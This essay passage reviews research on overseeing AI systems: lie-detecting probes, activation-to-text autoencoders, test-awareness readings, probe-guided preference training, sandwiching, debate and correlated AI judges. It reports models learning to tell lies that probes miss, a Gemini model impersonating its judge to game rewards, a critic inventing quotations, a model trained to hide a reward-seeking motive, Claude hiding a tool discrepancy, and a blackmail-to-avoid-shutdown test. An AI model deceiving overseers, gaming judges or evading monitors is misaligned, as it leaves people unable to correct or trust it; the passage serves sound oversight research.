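Probes have improved since then. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it should know is false. In a typical transcript, a model gives a true or false answer, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies yes or no. Their most elaborate probe is a small neural network that reads six of the model's layers at once, across all the tokens of the last exchange. During a test, the software fills in both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply and compares the probe's scores for the two.

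Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probe on two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so nobody could tell the lie from the honest denial by reading them. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. They also report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective.

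The earlier failures therefore look more like a weakness of small probes with narrow training data than a limit on probes in general. But the two organisms differ in which goal their training made familiar, so a probe could get this result by responding to that familiarity instead of to lying. This would hardly matter for the weak hope, since an auditor would be glad to find a hidden goal either way.

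The labels still depend on a definition of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a software tool; if the model says it once the testers remove a pressure to say otherwise; or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. These rules are sensible, but each can go wrong. A case from Anthropic shows how a tool result can mislead.

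Researchers there asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Under the rule about clear evidence, a tester could label that answer a lie. But the researchers traced which internal features had influenced the answer and found that Claude had apparently worked out 491 before using the tool. Claude may have been wrong to hide the conflict, but it probably believed the number it gave.

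### Turning activations into text

The researchers had first investigated that case with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences and needs no labelled lies. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study:

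1. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation (the whole list of numbers at one token) and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the result closer to the original.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

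1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one 1. The tools in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry most of the information in an activation, but between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is lost.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They later paraphrased the finished descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

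The descriptions also contain invented details. One description, for a rhyme about a rabbit, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that anyone can catch such errors by checking the text, but that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than specific details, and that claims are more reliable when they recur at several tokens. Both findings are based on claims about the text and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

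Sometimes a description leads to something people can verify. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

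### Testing a reading of "this is a test"

People cannot check any document to find out whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

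Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this reading against Claude's belief, so they checked whether such readings became more or less common when they should. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of the descriptions. They then made three comparisons.

Anthropic first compared tests with real use. It reports signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, though Claude never voiced a suspicion there, and on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% for conversations with real users. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing tests.

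Next, they took a pattern they had derived from prompts stating that Claude was being tested. The readings went up when they added this pattern to Claude's activations and down when they subtracted it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

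All three results were in the expected direction, but the comparisons with real use and with realistic prompts share a weakness. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might detect from traces of an artificial prompt that the text resembles a test, whether or not Claude had detected this. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it mainly shows that the tool can read a pattern the researchers put there.

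The readings also don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the tool detected it, apparently because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings only to compare one test with another.

The tool has also been tested on a case with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed an automatic scoring system would reward, and to hide this. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor that could read the activation descriptions found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% without the descriptions. Because the method usually fails, it can't show that a model has no hidden motives, but it can give investigators leads to check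 by other means.

Anthropic used the tool this way when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The tool takes too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. In the interpretability team's statement of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because of the concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down.

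## Using detectors to supervise AI that people cannot judge

Engineers who run a lie detector on a model's security report on a million lines of code can't confirm the verdict. But if they roughly know the detector's error rates, they can still use it to choose which of many reports most deserve an expert's time. Developers can also use its verdicts in training, which can tolerate some mistakes because it averages over thousands of verdicts. This works only while the mistakes stay roughly random, and training against a detector can teach a model to pass the detector instead of being honest.

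### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. Labellers who take the time to check the facts choose well but cost a lot, while those who work quickly may prefer a pleasing lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), which uses a probe to decide which answers the careful labellers see:

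1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on them.
2. The probe scores a much larger set of answers, arranged in pairs. Flagged answers go to a costly labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap one who doesn't.
3. The labellers' scores determine which answer in each pair counts as the preferred one.
4. The developer trains a reward model, a network that learns to score answers the way the labellers did.
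5. The chatbot learns to imitate the preferred answers. It then practises on its own, and training strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

In one training example, an app has mistakenly recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer reports the incident, and the other denies it.

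Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested SOLiD on much larger models. They gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a flagged lie −1, and a lie that the probe missed 2, because the cheap labeller likes it better than the truth. A standard formula turns these rewards into the chance that the lie becomes the preferred answer:

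P(lie preferred) = e^(reward of lie) / (e^(reward of lie) + e^(reward of truth))

Training treats a flagged lie as better than the truth in 0.37/(0.37 + 2.72), or 12%, of comparisons. For a missed lie, the share is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A miss therefore does more harm than letting one lie through, because training then favors that lie over the truth in most comparisons.

If the probe catches 70% of lies, the lie wins 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 73%, or about 30% of all comparisons. A model that lied at random would therefore lose most comparisons, but one that learned which lies the probe misses would win 73% of them. This probably explains a result in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model. When the model practised on its own answers and the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of its final answers were deceptive. The figure stayed below 25% with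 a training method that uses only a fixed set of answers, which gives the model little chance to discover which lies the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave recommend using SOLiD only with probes that catch more than 90% of lies.

Undetected lies were less common in larger models. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, they made up 34% of the final answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. The researchers counted a lie as undetected if it scored below one fixed threshold, regardless of the threshold used in training, so these figures are not the share of lies that the training probe missed. The largest model had only one training run, but the trend holds without it when the probe catches at least 80% of lies. Part of the improvement came from the larger models already lying less before they began to practise.

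The main practical obstacle was distribution shift. When its training data matched the answers it judged, the probe could catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers for all but the smallest models. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on answers written by other models and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high catch rates. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are lies and the probe catches 450. The costly labeller then has 735 answers to check if the false positive rate is 3%, but 5,200 if it is 50%, which saves the developer less than half the cost of checking everything.

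A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips the costly labeller and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if the answer is truthful. Undetected deception was about the same as in the standard version, at roughly 10% to 20% when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. SOLiD-Defer is more relevant to answers that nobody can judge, because the standard version depends on a labeller who can recognise a lie once the probe flags it.

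Much of the process was simulated, with fixed rules in place of both labellers and GPT-4o judging whether the final answers were deceptive. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie, and such pairs are rare in real training data. Other AI models wrote most of the lies, and each lie contradicted something in the prompt, so a careful reader could have caught it. The experiments show that SOLiD can work when the probe is very good at detecting lies of that kind. They are weak evidence that it would work for a report on a million lines of code, where the developer may have no confirmed lies to estimate the probe's true positive rate from.

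### Sandwiching

A developer who doubts the detector might instead rely on people helped by an AI assistant. Sandwiching is a way to test such arrangements before anyone depends on them. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts, who like the engineers cannot judge the model's answers on their own, try to get reliable answers from it without expert help. Researchers then check those answers using experts or an answer key.

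Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could chat with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
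| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model scored higher than either did alone, but this may not show that they were overseeing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, urge researchers to check whether a method does better than deferring to the model. On the exam questions, the participants barely did better than that. With four choices per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, as the participants did on their own. If that person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time (its score with plain prompting), they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, so the participants there seem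 to have done somewhat more than defer, for instance by asking the model for quotations and finding them in the text.

Someone who defers in this way catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, which are the ones where they need oversight. They may also not notice that they are missing mistakes. On the 84 exam questions where the group's combined confidence was at its 99% maximum, it was right 81% of the time. The study was also small, with four participants per task after Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for outperforming the model. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors don't.

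Neither of the simple methods that Recchia and colleagues tested had an overall advantage. In their main experiment, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An engineer who spends an afternoon investigating a false security report could similarly become more convinced by it.

A newer sandwiching study, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), had better results on a different kind of problem. The goal was for non-experts to get a website specification that matched what they had in mind. The system breaks the job into small decisions, and the user picks or ranks options or answers "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after ordinary conversation. The best alternative, Google's own coding tool, reached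 46% without asking the user anything, so the gain over it was only 9 percentage points. Another model played the users in most of the tests, and a third graded the results.

Breaking up the task works well here because users know what they want, even if they can't write a specification, so they can answer each small question. But whether the finished code has a security hole is a question of fact, and splitting it into smaller questions helps only if people can answer those correctly.

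### Debate

Debate is a method for finding such a question. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. If one model claims that the code is safe, its opponent has an incentive to point out a flaw. The first model may reply that an earlier check blocks the attack, and the opponent may answer that the check skips empty inputs. The engineers then have to judge only whether one function skips empty inputs, instead of reviewing a million lines of code.

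Mathematical analyses of debate prove that, under certain assumptions, a few human judgements are enough to catch a false claim. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people may make these judgements incorrectly. A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't isolate the mistake in a form the judge understands.

The best recent test with people is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions,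 accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

That is a real improvement, but it is not yet useful supervision. The percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly at first and 53 afterward, and 92 people who were guessing could plausibly get 53 right. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' answers, with more weight given to confident judges, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%.

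Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can use problems with known answers to test in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

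Debate can also replace the lie detector in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model, the judge, approved its solutions. The model soon learned to manipulate the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and did not decline. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the fairly small gap between that and the 72.6% peak.

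The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that stays safe if they run it for too long. But debate did not automatically favour the truth. The critic won almost every debate by writing more until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. They detected both failures because maths problems have known answers, and they warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder to resist on questions without them.

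According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers routinely have one AI model grade another's answers without any debate, which is much simpler. But the judge may make the same factual errors as the model it grades.

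*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nine models judged the answers of 39 others. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

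To measure resemblance, they compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If the actual figure is 91%, they agree 9 points more than chance, out of a possible 18, so a simplified measure of their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether they choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and more overlap between models from the same developer.

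An obvious remedy is to use a judge from another developer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives this some support. On MMLU, a model of the same size from another family spotted wrong answers as well as a much stronger model, but on a trivia benchmark the stronger checkers did better.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report less encouraging results in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They paired 15 open models and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, both accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another type, shared errors were slightly more common between families than within them. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since disagreement between models can be a good sign of error even if many errors produce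 no disagreement.

Reading the models' activations with probes did not make their errors less correlated either. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes, but only because the probes were more accurate. If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. With the correlation of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found for written answers, both would accept 8%.

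Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models that grade against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors, because human graders disagreed about part of the material.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without an answer key. A tester asks both models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake, and anyone can confirm this without knowing arithmetic. For written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose models that consistently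 accept the false claim and reject the true one. The engineers could use the same check by asking, in separate conversations, whether a function can receive unchecked input and whether it can't. Contradictory answers would be a good reason to distrust the judge, but consistent answers would be little reason to trust it.

### How this differs from judging reviews and photographs

Developers can study the suspected model directly, though they have no equivalent of the journal's archive. They can run the model as often as they like, change one detail of the situation and read its activations. This lets them produce more test cases than the journal could, but few of these cases are unprompted lies.

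Reviewers who want to avoid being flagged can use a humanizer or try a few versions on a public detector, though many won't bother. A model can learn to evade a detector during training without intending to. If the reward model gives higher scores to lies that the probe misses, thousands of small adjustments will push the model towards telling them. But developers control which detectors the model trains against, and a journal has no such control over its reviewers. Developers can keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check the result, as Cundy and Gleave advise. This protection weakens each time they see a bad result and retrain until the second detector no longer flags the model.

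The engineers also have more reason to worry about misses than false flags, unlike the journal, which needs a strict threshold to protect innocent reviewers. A false flag on a model's answer mostly wastes an expert's time. If missing a lie is 99 times as bad as a needless check, the engineers should check any answer with more than a 1% chance of being a lie. A detector built for journals, with very few false positives and a fair number of misses, would be a poor choice for them. But they can't keep lowering the threshold, because experts have limited time, and under SOLiD-Defer each false flag also penalises an honest answer.

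The journal will probably never learn who wrote most of its flagged reviews. Some claims by AI systems, such as claims about code, are easier to settle because the program eventually crashes or an attacker finds a security hole, but by then the code may be running in thousands of places. A model's false statement about its own goals might be discovered only when the model acts on them, if at all. Developers can improve their chances of catching false claims by keeping old models and their answers so that they can apply a better detector later, whereas the journal can keep its reviews but can't run the reviewer again.
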